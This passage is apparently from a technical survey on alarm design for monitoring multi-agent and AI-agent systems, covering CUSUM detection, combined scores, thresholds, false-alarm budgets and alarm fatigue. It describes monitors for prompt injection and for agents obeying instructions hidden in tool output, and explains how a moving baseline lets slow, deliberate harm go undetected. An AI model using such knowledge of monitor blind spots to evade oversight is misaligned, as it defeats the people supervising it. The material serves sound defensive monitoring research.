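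Wang's second argument concerns which alerts people should examine when they can't examine them all. The highest-scoring alerts may all reflect the same weakness, so checking eight of them may reveal little more than checking one. Wang instead chooses a fixed number of alerts that maximise

total fragility − λ × total similarity between the chosen alerts

where λ sets how much variety matters. When choosing 8 days from the 15 with the highest scores, a λ of 0.5 increased variety by 24% and lowered average fragility by 5%. Gains in variety are unsurprising, since the formula rewards it. A more useful test measured how many of 73 labelled breaks in market behaviour the chosen days helped to catch. The share rose from 5% with the highest scores to 13% with the varied choice. An older method that also penalises similarity reached 15%, so the evidence favours varied alerts more than this particular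 way of choosing them.

### Updating the risk when one agent is near failure

If agents tend to deviate together, trouble in one is evidence about the others. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*. In their model, agents exchange messages to agree on a meeting time, with random disturbances and a fixed communication delay. An agent fails when it deviates too far from the group's average. Once the system settles, the deviations follow a joint normal distribution, and the communication network determines their covariances.

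Suppose the monitor observes that agent k has deviation y. It updates the expected deviation μ and variance σ² of any other agent j as follows:

new μⱼ = μⱼ + (σⱼₖ/σₖ²)(y − μₖ)

new σⱼ² = σⱼ² − σⱼₖ²/σₖ²

where σⱼₖ is the covariance of the two deviations, given everything observed so far. For example, suppose two agents have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.6 and a failure limit of 3. Before any observation, each has a 0.27% chance of being past its limit. If the monitor then observes the first agent at 2.5, the second agent's expected deviation becomes 1.5 and its standard deviation 0.8. Its chance of being past the limit rises to about 3%, 11 times as high, although the first agent is still within its own limit. When the monitor observes another agent, it can apply the same step again without recalculating everything from the beginning.

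The branching number gives the average number of further failures, whereas this method estimates which agents are now at risk. Liu and colleagues measure that risk by the average size of an agent's worst deviations, such as the worst 10%. In simulated networks of 20 agents, the risk stayed close to the failed agents when each agent communicated only with its neighbours in a line. The risk was the same for all remaining agents when every agent communicated with every other, and highest at the hub when all messages passed through one agent. When messages were delayed, adding connections could increase the risk near failed agents.

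Liu and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the risk in any such network, and none of 10,000 randomly generated networks fell below it. These are mathematical results and simulations, with no data from real failures. The update assumes that the covariances stay the same as agents fail. In a real cascade, a failing agent may stop sending messages or pass its work to others, and estimates based on the old covariances could be badly wrong about which agents are at risk.

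## Adding up evidence over time

The combination rules described so far use the scores from one look at a time. If a hazard raises the scores of all 20 agents by only 0.2 standard deviations, the plain sum detects just 15% of dangerous looks at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. But many hazards, such as a surgeon's fatigue, persist from one look to the next, while random noise mostly changes. By adding up scores over many looks, a monitor can detect a lasting shift that is too small to stand out in any single look.

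### The cumulative sum

A plain running total of the scores makes a poor alarm because it wanders. If each safe score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the total after n looks has a standard deviation of √n, so it will cross any fixed limit sooner or later. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, corrects this with two changes. At each look, the monitor adds the new score x, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and replaces any negative result with zero:

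new total = max(0, old total + x − k)

The alarm fires when the total passes a limit h. Because of the allowance, the total tends to fall on safe looks. Without the floor at zero, a long safe period would push the total far below zero, and a later hazard would first have to raise it back to zero.

*Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), works through 20 simulated samples whose average rises slightly starting at sample 11. The allowance is 0.25 and the limit is about 5.6.

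| Sample | Standardized score | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.13 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −0.94 | 0.00 |
| 5 to 7 | −0.91 to 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 (alarm) |

At sample 4 the sum is 0.90 − 0.94 − 0.25 = −0.29, so the total returns to zero. The alarm fires at sample 13, although no single score has reached 3. The last zero also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. Here the estimate is sample 8, which is three samples too early.

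Detection after three samples was lucky. The simulated change raises the standardized score by only 0.45 on average, but the ten scores after the change happened to average about 1.4. With these settings, detecting a shift of 0.45 typically takes about 22 samples.

The best allowance is half the shift the monitor is meant to detect. For a normal score that rises by δ, the log likelihood ratio given earlier equals δ(x − δ/2), so a CUSUM with an allowance of δ/2 adds up log likelihood ratios across looks, much as the best rule for a known hazard adds them across agents. As Bourazas notes, Moustakides proved in 1986 that this choice gives the shortest delay for a shift of δ among all charts with the same average time between false alarms.

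### Time between false alarms and delay to detection

An alarm that runs continuously will eventually fire by chance, so statisticians judge it by two averages. The average time between false alarms is the expected number of checks before the alarm fires when nothing is wrong. The average delay to detection is the expected number of checks from the start of a hazard until the alarm fires.

If a rule is applied to each look separately and the looks are independent, these averages are 1 divided by the false alarm rate and 1 divided by the detection rate. A false alarm rate of 2.7% means one false alarm every 37 looks on average. At one look per minute, staff would get more than one false alarm an hour, so continuous monitoring usually needs a stricter limit.

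For a CUSUM of normal scores, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both averages:

average number of looks ≈ (e^(2db) − 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here b is h + 1.166, and d is the allowance minus the actual shift. When the shift is zero, the formula gives the time between false alarms.

Suppose again that a hazard raises the scores of 20 independent agents by 0.2 standard deviations each. The monitor divides their sum by √20 to get a group score with a standard deviation of 1. The hazard raises this group score by 0.2 × √20, or 0.89. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, the CUSUM detects the shift in about 12 looks.

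| Monitor | Average looks between false alarms | Average looks to detection |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM of the group score | 940 | 12 |
| Single-look limit of 3 on the group score | 740 | 57 |
| CUSUM of one agent's score | 940 | 200 |

The CUSUM of the group score detects the shift nearly five times as fast as the single-look limit and produces fewer false alarms. The CUSUM of one agent's score is slow because the agent's shift of 0.2 is smaller than the allowance, so the total still tends downward and only an unusual run of high scores sets off the alarm. Tuning it for a shift of 0.2, with an allowance of 0.1 and a limit of 14.5, reduces the delay to about 109 looks, still nine times as long as for the group.

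Running a separate CUSUM for each agent and alerting when any of them passes 5 would produce a false alarm about once every 47 looks. Raising the limit to about 8 would restore the average of 940 looks between false alarms, but detection would then take more than 65 looks. For a hazard that affects every agent slightly, the monitor should combine the agents' scores before accumulating them.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms much more than it delays detection. In tables published by the software company SAS, raising the limit from 5 to 6 with an allowance of 0.5 increases the average time between false alarms from 931 looks to 2,553. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 10.4 looks to 12.4. False alarms come at irregular times, so even with an average of 940 looks between them, the chance of one in the first 100 looks is about 10%.

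### Noise that lasts

These figures assume that the noise at one look is independent of the noise at the next. In an example from Bourazas, settings that should produce a false alarm every 200 looks produce one every 38 looks if half of each deviation carries over to the next look. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

Correlation between agents also lengthens the delay. If each pair of the 20 agents has a correlation of 0.2, the shift in the group score falls from 0.89 to 0.41 standard deviations, and the CUSUM takes about 58 looks instead of 12. Adding agents would barely help, for the reasons given in the previous section, but adding looks would, as long as the shared noise takes a new value at each look. If the shared noise lasts, as when every agent is busy all afternoon, it resembles a hazard and the CUSUM will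 accumulate it too.

### When there is too little time

A CUSUM raises an alarm only if the hazard continues long enough for the total to reach its limit. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested this on individual AI agents that work through tasks in steps. One monitor predicted each step from the earlier ones and added up the prediction errors with a CUSUM. A simpler monitor measured how unusual each step was without using any history.

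Dubey compared them on 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, such as repetitive loops. When a run lasted at most three steps after the failure began, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler monitor's. With four to eight steps the advantage was 14 points, and with nine or more it was 40. The advantage grew with time, as one would expect from accumulating evidence, but the monitors also differ in other ways, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.

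On a collection of agent runs from another project, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of their onset. The CUSUM monitor detected only 4.8% of all the failures, with a limit meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. For fast failures, a single-look rule on a strong signal may be the only useful alarm, and running it alongside a CUSUM covers both fast and slow failures.

### Combining the agents' cumulative sums

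The CUSUM of a group score works well when the hazard affects all agents equally and at the same time. If it affects only a few agents, the others add mostly noise to the score. The monitor can instead keep a separate CUSUM for each agent and then combine the totals.

*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposes adding the agents' totals and raising the alarm when the sum passes a limit. The agents need not change at the same moment, because each total keeps the evidence about its own agent. The method suits a hazard that reaches agents one after another, such as a spreading error. Chan (2015) lists low computation among the method's advantages, since the monitor stores only one number per agent.

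Another option is to raise the alarm when the largest total passes a limit, which applies the alarm-if-any rule to accumulated evidence. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) describes this rule as simple but poor at detecting changes that affect many data streams.

Often nobody knows in advance how many agents a hazard will affect. For this case, Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, developed a mixture rule. It assumes that the hazard affects each agent with probability p₀. For every possible starting time within a recent window, it calculates

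Σ ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(Uᵢ²/2))

where Uᵢ is the sum of agent i's scores since that time, divided by the square root of the number of looks. The rule sets Uᵢ to zero if it is negative. The monitor uses the starting time that gives the largest result and compares that result with a limit.

The formula reduces the influence of weak evidence. With p₀ = 0.1, an agent whose U²/2 is 1 contributes about 0.16, while an agent whose U²/2 is 5 contributes about 2.8, or 17 times as much. Many unaffected agents with slightly raised scores therefore add less noise than they would in a plain sum. The rule also estimates the size of each agent's shift from the data, so the user does not need to specify it.

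Xie and Siegmund compared the methods on 100 simulated agents, with a shift of one standard deviation in each affected agent and about 5,000 looks between false alarms. The table gives the average delay in looks. Their version of the largest-total rule also estimates the size of the shift.

| Agents affected | Largest total | Mei's sum | Mixture, p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
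| 3 | 18.1 | 23.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The largest total is fastest when only one agent is affected, and Mei's sum becomes faster than it somewhere between five and ten affected agents. The mixture is fastest when three or more agents are affected, and with one affected agent it is only about six looks slower than the largest total. Mei proved that the sum minimizes the delay for every possible set of affected agents, but only in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare. At 5,000 looks between false alarms, the sum takes twice as long as the largest total to detect one affected agent.

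The assumed share p₀ has little effect on the delay. When 30 of the 100 agents were affected, assuming 10% instead of the correct 30% lengthened the delay from 3.2 looks to 3.6. For larger groups, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two mixtures at once, one for a small share and one for a large one. With one affected agent among 400 and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the pair took 17.8 looks, compared with 23.3 for a single mixture.

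The mixture's practical drawback is that the monitor needs every agent's recent scores to search for the starting time. Xie and Siegmund used a window of 200 looks. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) describes a less demanding compromise, which subtracts a fixed amount from each agent's CUSUM and adds up only what remains above zero. In a similar simulation, subtracting 2.3 gave delays of 34 looks for one affected agent, 11 for five and 3 for all 100. On safe looks, at most 10% of the agents on average would have anything to report, which helps when communication is limited.

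Hazards can also grow gradually. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) adapts the mixture to a problem that makes some agents' average scores rise or fall steadily, at unknown rates. The accumulated deviation then grows with the square of the elapsed time, so early observations contain little evidence and later ones much more.

All these methods test for changes in the agents' own scores. For the two vehicles on the narrow road, the monitor would first have to calculate whether their choices differ at each look, and could then apply a CUSUM to those results.

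### When normal behaviour changes

A CUSUM accumulates any lasting departure from its baseline, even a harmless one. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, a harmless rise of 0.75 standard deviations produces a false alarm about every 17 looks. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed language models with this kind of change detection, but lists many reasons their behaviour may shift, such as new users, model updates and changes in the documents or tools the models use.

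A baseline from one system may not suit another. Dubey set up a monitor on one open language model and applied it to another doing the same tasks. The monitor's AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. A new baseline from the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens when a whole group of AI agents keeps learning. They first reduce the group's behaviour to a single curve:

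1. At each time step, the monitor asks every agent the same questions. An embedding model converts the answers into lists of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers.
2. The monitor measures how much the answers differ between every pair of agents and times. It then places each agent at each time as a point on a map, so that distances on the map match those differences as closely as possible.
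3. It compares the whole set of agents' points at one time with the set at every other time. A second map, with only one dimension, turns these comparisons into one number for each time step.

Successive numbers form the system's curve. A control chart raises the alarm when the curve moves more than a chosen number of standard deviations, such as three, from its average over a reference period. The reference period can be the same early period every time (a fixed baseline) or the most recent steps (a moving baseline).

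The simulated group had five agents, each built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with its own store of remembered answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about today's weather. Each agent began with some of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so a healthy group had to keep replacing old answers.

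Helm and colleagues set the fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300. After that, the curve drifted below its lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the curve stayed mostly within its limits. They also simulated an agent that began to give bad answers. The moving baseline produced clear alarms when the change was sudden, but when it was gradual, the curve stayed mostly within its limits while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined.

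### How a moving baseline absorbs a change

Helm and colleagues prove a lemma that explains the missed alarms. The chart calculates

(current score − average of the last w scores) / standard deviation of the last w scores

and raises the alarm when the result is too far from zero. Suppose every score from some moment on is higher by δ. After w looks, all the scores in the window include the same rise. It cancels in the numerator and doesn't affect the standard deviation, so the alarm fires no more often than it did before the change. The chart has only w looks in which to detect a lasting shift.

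The signal also fades within those w looks. With a window of 200 and a shift of three standard deviations, the current score is at first three standard deviations above the window's average. After 100 looks, half the window has shifted and the gap has halved to 1.5. The mixture of old and new scores has also raised the window's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.8, so the chart shows a deviation of only about 0.8 standard deviations.

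A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, because the baseline absorbs the shift, but it can still add up small deviations while the shift is entering the window. In the 20-agent example, detection takes about 12 looks, and a 200-look window would absorb only about 6% of the shift in that time. The CUSUM of one agent needs about 200 looks even with a fixed baseline, so a moving baseline would absorb most of the shift before the CUSUM detected it. The window should therefore be much longer than the expected detection delay, but short enough to follow harmless change.

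This creates a trade-off between tolerating learning and catching slow harm. A fixed baseline continues to register slow harm however long it takes, but legitimate learning also sets off the alarm. A moving baseline adjusts to learning, but it also adjusts to harmful change that comes slowly enough. Helm and colleagues prove this for their two types of chart under certain assumptions. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every slow, deliberate harm, but that for any particular pattern of slow harm, some monitor could catch it.

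The lemma assumes that scores on safe looks are independent and follow the same distribution, and that the change shifts their average but not their spread. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition did not hold even in their simulation, and a moving baseline would be unnecessary if it did. They expect similar results under weaker conditions. The cancellation is simple arithmetic, so it probably matters in real systems too, although the exact alarm rates may differ. Their proof about slow harm also assumes that the curve moves in proportion to the amount of harmful behaviour, but they do not derive this from the agents' behaviour.

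The main simulation used only one type of agent, and every agent could talk to every other. Helm and colleagues calculated each curve from the complete record, including later steps a live monitor wouldn't have yet. A live version would have to build its map from an early reference period and keep it fixed, so bad behaviour during that period could distort all later results. The curve also doesn't identify which agent caused a change.

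A monitor can avoid part of the trade-off by tracking a measure that legitimate learning shouldn't make worse. In this simulation, accuracy on the 40 permanent questions would be such a measure, and a fixed baseline for it would not penalize agents for keeping up with the changing answers. For other measures, people could decide when to replace the baseline. Xie suggests that an alarm may lead to human review or recalibration, with new guarantees for the new conditions. If the baseline changed only after such a review, learning would still set off alarms, but slow harm could not become part of the baseline unless a reviewer accepted it.

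## Where to set the collective threshold

In the 20-agent example, an alarm on the sum with a threshold of 8.64 detects 99.4% of widespread hazards at a false alarm rate of 2.7%. If only 1 look in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 looks the alarm catches about 99 of the 100 dangers. It also fires on about 2,700 safe looks, so only about 3.6% of its alarms are real.

Whether 8.64 is a good threshold depends on how often danger occurs and how bad each kind of error is, and the scores don't include that information. There are four common ways to choose a threshold, and each needs different information.

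| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed false alarm budget | Records of safe looks that resemble future ones, and a tolerable number of false alarms |
| Minimum expected cost | The likelihood ratio, the frequency of danger and the cost of each error |
| Calibration | Enough past or simulated dangers that resemble future ones |
| Expert judgement | People who can recognise a dangerous combination |

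### A fixed budget of false alarms

With a false-alarm budget, the operators first decide how many false alarms they can accept, then choose the lowest threshold that stays within that number on recorded safe looks. This is the easiest method to apply to a new system because it requires no examples of danger.

A false alarm rate is easier to judge as a number of alarms per day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) makes this conversion for industrial plants that take a reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and 1% gives about 29. With readings that frequent, the 2.7% in the example would give about 78. Blakely leaves each site to decide how many it can tolerate.

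The false alarm budget also has to specify whether it applies to each look or to a whole operation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per look will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of safe tasks if it takes ten independent looks at each, and in 64% if it takes 20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. To keep false alarms to 5% of safe operations with 100 looks each, the 20-agent monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per look. That raises the threshold on the sum to 14.7 and lowers the detection rate to 88% per look.

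A threshold that stays within the false alarm budget on old records can exceed it on new ones. Gao tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether it would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. With thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, the two main monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. When scores are coarse, a threshold can instead be too strict to raise any alerts. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of 48 runs of a warning system for AI agents raised none under a nominal 10% budget. So many successful tasks received the highest risk score that alerting even at that score would have exceeded the budget.

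### Weighing the two errors

A budget does not account for how much harm a miss does. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the alternative, which is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected loss.

Let p be the probability of danger given the current scores, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p·C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

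p / (1 − p) ≥ C_F / C_M

By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the scores are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If π is the share of looks that are dangerous, the monitor should therefore alert when

likelihood ratio ≥ [(1 − π) / π] · (C_F / C_M)

The threshold rises with the prior odds of safety, so the alarm needs stronger evidence when danger is rare. Weaker evidence is enough when missing a danger would do serious harm.

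In the example, the prior odds of safety are 999 to 1. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to reach 999/500, or about 2. The logarithm of the ratio for the 20 scores is their sum minus 10, so the threshold on the sum is 10 + ln 2, or about 10.7. The table compares the results, counting each miss as 500 false alarms.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms that are real | Cost per 1,000 looks |
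|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-if-any, threshold 3 | 2.7% | 37% | 1.4% | 342 |
| Sum, threshold 8.64 | 2.7% | 99.4% | 3.6% | 29 |
| Sum, threshold 10.7 | 0.84% | 98% | 10% | 18 |

Having no alarm would result in a loss of 500. Even under the rule with the lowest loss, nine in ten alarms are false, because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that a 1 in 501 chance of danger is enough to justify an alarm.

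Operators often have to guess the costs, but the rule still works with fairly bad guesses. Overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold lowers the threshold to 8.4, and underestimating it tenfold raises the threshold to 13.0. Either mistake raises the cost per 1,000 looks from 18 to a little over 30, which is still a small fraction of 500. An error in the frequency of danger has nearly the same effect on the threshold, because for rare dangers the threshold depends almost entirely on the product of that frequency and the cost of a miss.

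The cost rule can also allow more false alarms than a fixed budget would. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the rule gives a false alarm rate of 8.7% and a detection rate of 75% with the same costs. Keeping the false alarm rate at 2.7% would reduce the detection rate to 54% and raise the total cost by about a fifth.

C_M should include only the harm that an alarm could have prevented. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for simulated robot arms whose operators respond to an alarm by stopping the arm and restarting the task. One monitor detected 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. By the paper's figures, each detection prevented about 0.09 times as much loss as a restart causes, while each false alarm caused about 1.24 times as much. With failures in about 14% of runs, the monitor would do more harm than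 good if its false alarm rate exceeded 1.01%. It had been tuned for 5% and reached 7.25%, so running the robots without it would have led to less loss. Even for a detector that spotted every failure immediately, the limit would have been only about 3%.

### Calibrating on known dangers

If operators have examples of danger, they can try many thresholds and keep the one that best separates dangerous observations from safe ones. Perez and colleagues' simulator did something similar when it labelled the states just before a failure as alerts.

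*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) shows why a threshold needs calibrating for each monitor. Two language models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B, each scored the same 1,000 synthetic messages from 0 to 1 on five kinds of risk. Half of the messages were attacks. The default thresholds were 0.7 for prompt injection (an attempt to override an agent's instructions) and 0.5 for the other four risks. With these thresholds, Gemma detected 84% of the attacks and flagged 11% of the harmless messages, while Qwen detected 43% and flagged 2%.

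Gosmar and Dahl then scaled all five limits up or down together. They used half of the conversations to find the scale with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the positive predictive value. The best limits were 0.43 times the defaults for Gemma and 0.60 times for Qwen. The table shows the results on the other half. Its last column applies the costs from the 20-agent example, with 1 attack in 1,000 messages.

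| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, default limits | 85.0% | 9.8% | 173 |
| Gemma, calibrated | 89.5% | 13.9% | 192 |
| Qwen, default limits | 39.7% | 1.6% | 318 |
| Qwen, calibrated | 68.9% | 4.1% | 196 |

Calibration closed most of the gap between the models' F1 scores. Many of the attacks that Qwen missed before calibration had scores just below the limits.

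The calibrated limits suit a stream in which half the messages are attacks. In the test, 95% of calibrated Qwen's alarms were real, but if only 1 in 1,000 messages were an attack, about 1.7% would be real. At the costs in the table, calibration makes Qwen much better and Gemma slightly worse. Gemma's difference is small enough that, on 511 messages, it could be chance.

This sweep scores each message by its largest ratio of risk to limit across the five categories. That amounts to an alarm-if-any rule within one message, so the sweep doesn't test a collective threshold. Gosmar and Dahl also did not test for collusion between agents. But a collective alert that adds up scores from different models would run into the same problem, since a 0.5 from Qwen evidently means more than a 0.5 from Gemma.

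### Too few failures to learn from

Records of collective failures are scarce. If danger occurs in 1 look in 1,000, collecting 30 dangerous looks takes about 30,000 looks, and many of the 30 may come from the same incident. Separate logs for each agent may also omit the links between agents that made the incident dangerous.

A small record can support only weak conclusions. If a monitor's true false alarm rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms in N independent safe looks is (1 − f)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when

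f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

After N checks in safe conditions without a false alarm, we can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 such checks, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The same reasoning applies to misses. A monitor that has caught all of 30 independent dangers could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. If it has caught all three recorded failures, its miss rate could be as high as 63%.

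Gao's procedure sets no threshold when there are too few safe cases to support one. A test on web tasks had only 23 independent safe cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false alarm rate, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success. With 372 safe cases, the procedure could set a threshold that 11 of them exceeded and still give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was below 5%.

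These figures are valid only if the looks are independent. In another test, Gao ran the same task ten times and counted the ten attempts as one case. Similarly, 100 looks at one operation by a tired surgeon are far less informative than one look at each of 100 operations.

Simulation can supply as many dangers as anyone wants, including ones too harmful to stage. It can show whether a combination rule responds to a danger and which of two rules responds sooner. But it contains only the interactions its designers built in, and it can't show how often a danger occurs in reality.

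Blakely's results suggest that detection rates from a simulator are also unreliable. He added the same types of artificial disturbance to data from a simulated chemical plant and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, then ran 11 detectors at a 0.1% false alarm rate. When a disturbance made the flow oscillate, the best classical statistical detector flagged every disturbed sample on the simulator but only 6% on the real facility. When a sensor drifted, the best neural network's detection rate fell from 100% to 10%. The detectors' ranking carried over better, with about 22% of pairs changing order, though the evidence for this is statistically fragile. The two plants run different processes, which may explain part of the drop.

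A sensible approach is to compare combination rules on simulated dangers, then set the threshold using real observations of safe situations. The false alarm rate is then based on real data, but the detection rate remains provisional until it has been tested on real dangers.

### What experts can add

Experts may know that a combination is dangerous before it has caused an accident. An anaesthetist can tell without a database that falling blood pressure is more worrying when the surgeon has just reported heavy bleeding. Where there are no records, expert judgement may be the only basis for a threshold.

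Choosing the right threshold for a combined measure is much harder, as Perez and colleagues found with their predefined thresholds. Experts can check a proposed threshold by working out the trade-off it implies between misses and false alarms. In the 20-agent example, with 1 dangerous look in 1,000, a threshold of 12 is best if one miss is as bad as about 135 false alarms, while 8.64 implies about 3,900. A surgeon may have no opinion on whether the threshold should be 9 or 12, but can probably say whether avoiding one missed danger is worth 135 unnecessary interruptions.

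### Which agents to combine

So far, the monitor has combined the scores of all 20 agents. A hazard that affects only two of them is easier to detect in the sum of those two scores than in the sum of all 20. But each additional group the monitor checks is another chance for a false alarm, and 20 agents form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and, in total, 1,048,555 groups of two or more.

The simplest correction is the Bonferroni method, which divides the false alarm budget by the number of groups. The table shows the effect with a total budget of 2.7%. The limit is the number of standard deviations by which a group's sum must exceed its safe average to raise an alarm. The last two columns give the detection rate of the test on exactly the affected group, if the monitor includes that group.

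| Groups tested | Limit for each | All 20 agents rise by 1 | Two agents rise by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 99.4% | 82% |
| 5 | 2.55 | 97% | 61% |
| 190 | 3.63 | 80% | 21% |
| 1,048,555 | 5.45 | 16% | 0.4% |

Testing five groups instead of one barely affects the detection of widespread hazards, but testing every possible group ruins it. The groups overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur on the same looks, which makes the correction for multiple tests stricter than necessary. With a long enough record of safe looks, the operators could apply all the tests to each look and find a lower threshold that still keeps false alarms within the allowed rate. Even with that threshold, searching a million groups would make hazards much harder to detect.

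It is better to choose a few groups in advance, each for a specific reason. Agents that draw on the same account belong together because their spending adds up. Agents that run on the same model or pass work to one another also form natural groups. If someone picks a group because its scores look high, the group's limit has to allow for all the other groups they could have picked for the same reason.

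### One budget for both kinds of alarm

Individual and collective alarms usually reach the same people, so they should share one false alarm budget. The individual alarms' share has to cover all the agents, so with 20 agents, each gets about a twentieth of that share.

The earlier example of running two rules together split a budget of 2.7% equally, but an equal split isn't always best.

| Collective alarm's share | Individual threshold | All 20 agents rise by 1 | One agent rises by 4 |
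|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.03 | at least 95% | at least 84% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 99% | 80% |
| 90% | 3.64 | at least 99% | at least 64% |

With a tenth of the budget, the collective alarm detects at least 95% of widespread hazards, and the individual thresholds rise only from 3 to 3.03. If the two hazards were equally common and harmful, giving the collective alarm any share between 10% and 50% would work about equally well. A weaker collective hazard would justify a larger share. In general, the budget should be split so that a small addition to either alarm's share would prevent the same expected harm.

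Operators can also adjust the split while the system runs. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) divides a total alert budget of 0.05 among five norms of behaviour and keeps updating each norm's share. In its runs, the total never exceeded the budget by more than 0.01.

A system can stay within its overall false-alarm budget even if most of the false alarms come from one part of it. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor raised false alarms on only 2.7% of safe cases, but both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%. Two cases are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but a team that has to handle most of the false alarms may need its own budget.

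### When people stop responding

The cost rule assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. But frequent false alarms may also make people slower to respond to real alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward required no action. The researchers measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared this with how many alarms for the same patient had required no action in the previous two hours.

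| Such alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model. In the ward's raw data, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30. The slowdown was among the slowest responses, and the time within which nurses answered 90% of alarms rose from 25 minutes to 64. The study was also too small to adjust for workload, so busy nurses may have had both more alarms and less time to answer them.

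Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a much smaller effect on the most serious alarms. They analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would delay the median confirmation by less than one second for high-severity alarms and by about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff may protect their response to the alarms they consider most important. The difference may also arise because high-severity alarms kept sounding until someone confirmed them at the bedside, while the others fell silent if the patient's readings returned to normal.

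Fatigue from false alarms can make a higher threshold better even if the only goal is to respond to dangers in time. Suppose that each percentage point of false alarms in the 20-agent example reduces the share of real alarms that get a timely response by five points, a figure invented for illustration. With the threshold at 10.7, the monitor detects 98.1% of dangers, and staff respond in time to 94.0%. Raising the threshold to 11.9 lowers the detection rate to 96.4%, but timely responses rise slightly, to 94.6%, and the false alarm rate falls by more than half, from 0.84% to 0.38%. Operators of a real system would have to measure how much false alarms reduce timely responses.

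### Matching the response to the evidence

A monitor can respond to suspicious activity by logging it, flagging it for human review, slowing the system down or stopping the system entirely. Less disruptive responses need less evidence, so each response should have its own threshold.

Suppose an unchecked danger causes 500 units of harm. A review costs 1 unit and prevents half of the harm, slowing down costs 10 and prevents 80%, and stopping costs 100 and prevents all of it. If p is the probability of danger, the expected total costs are:

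- no response: 500p
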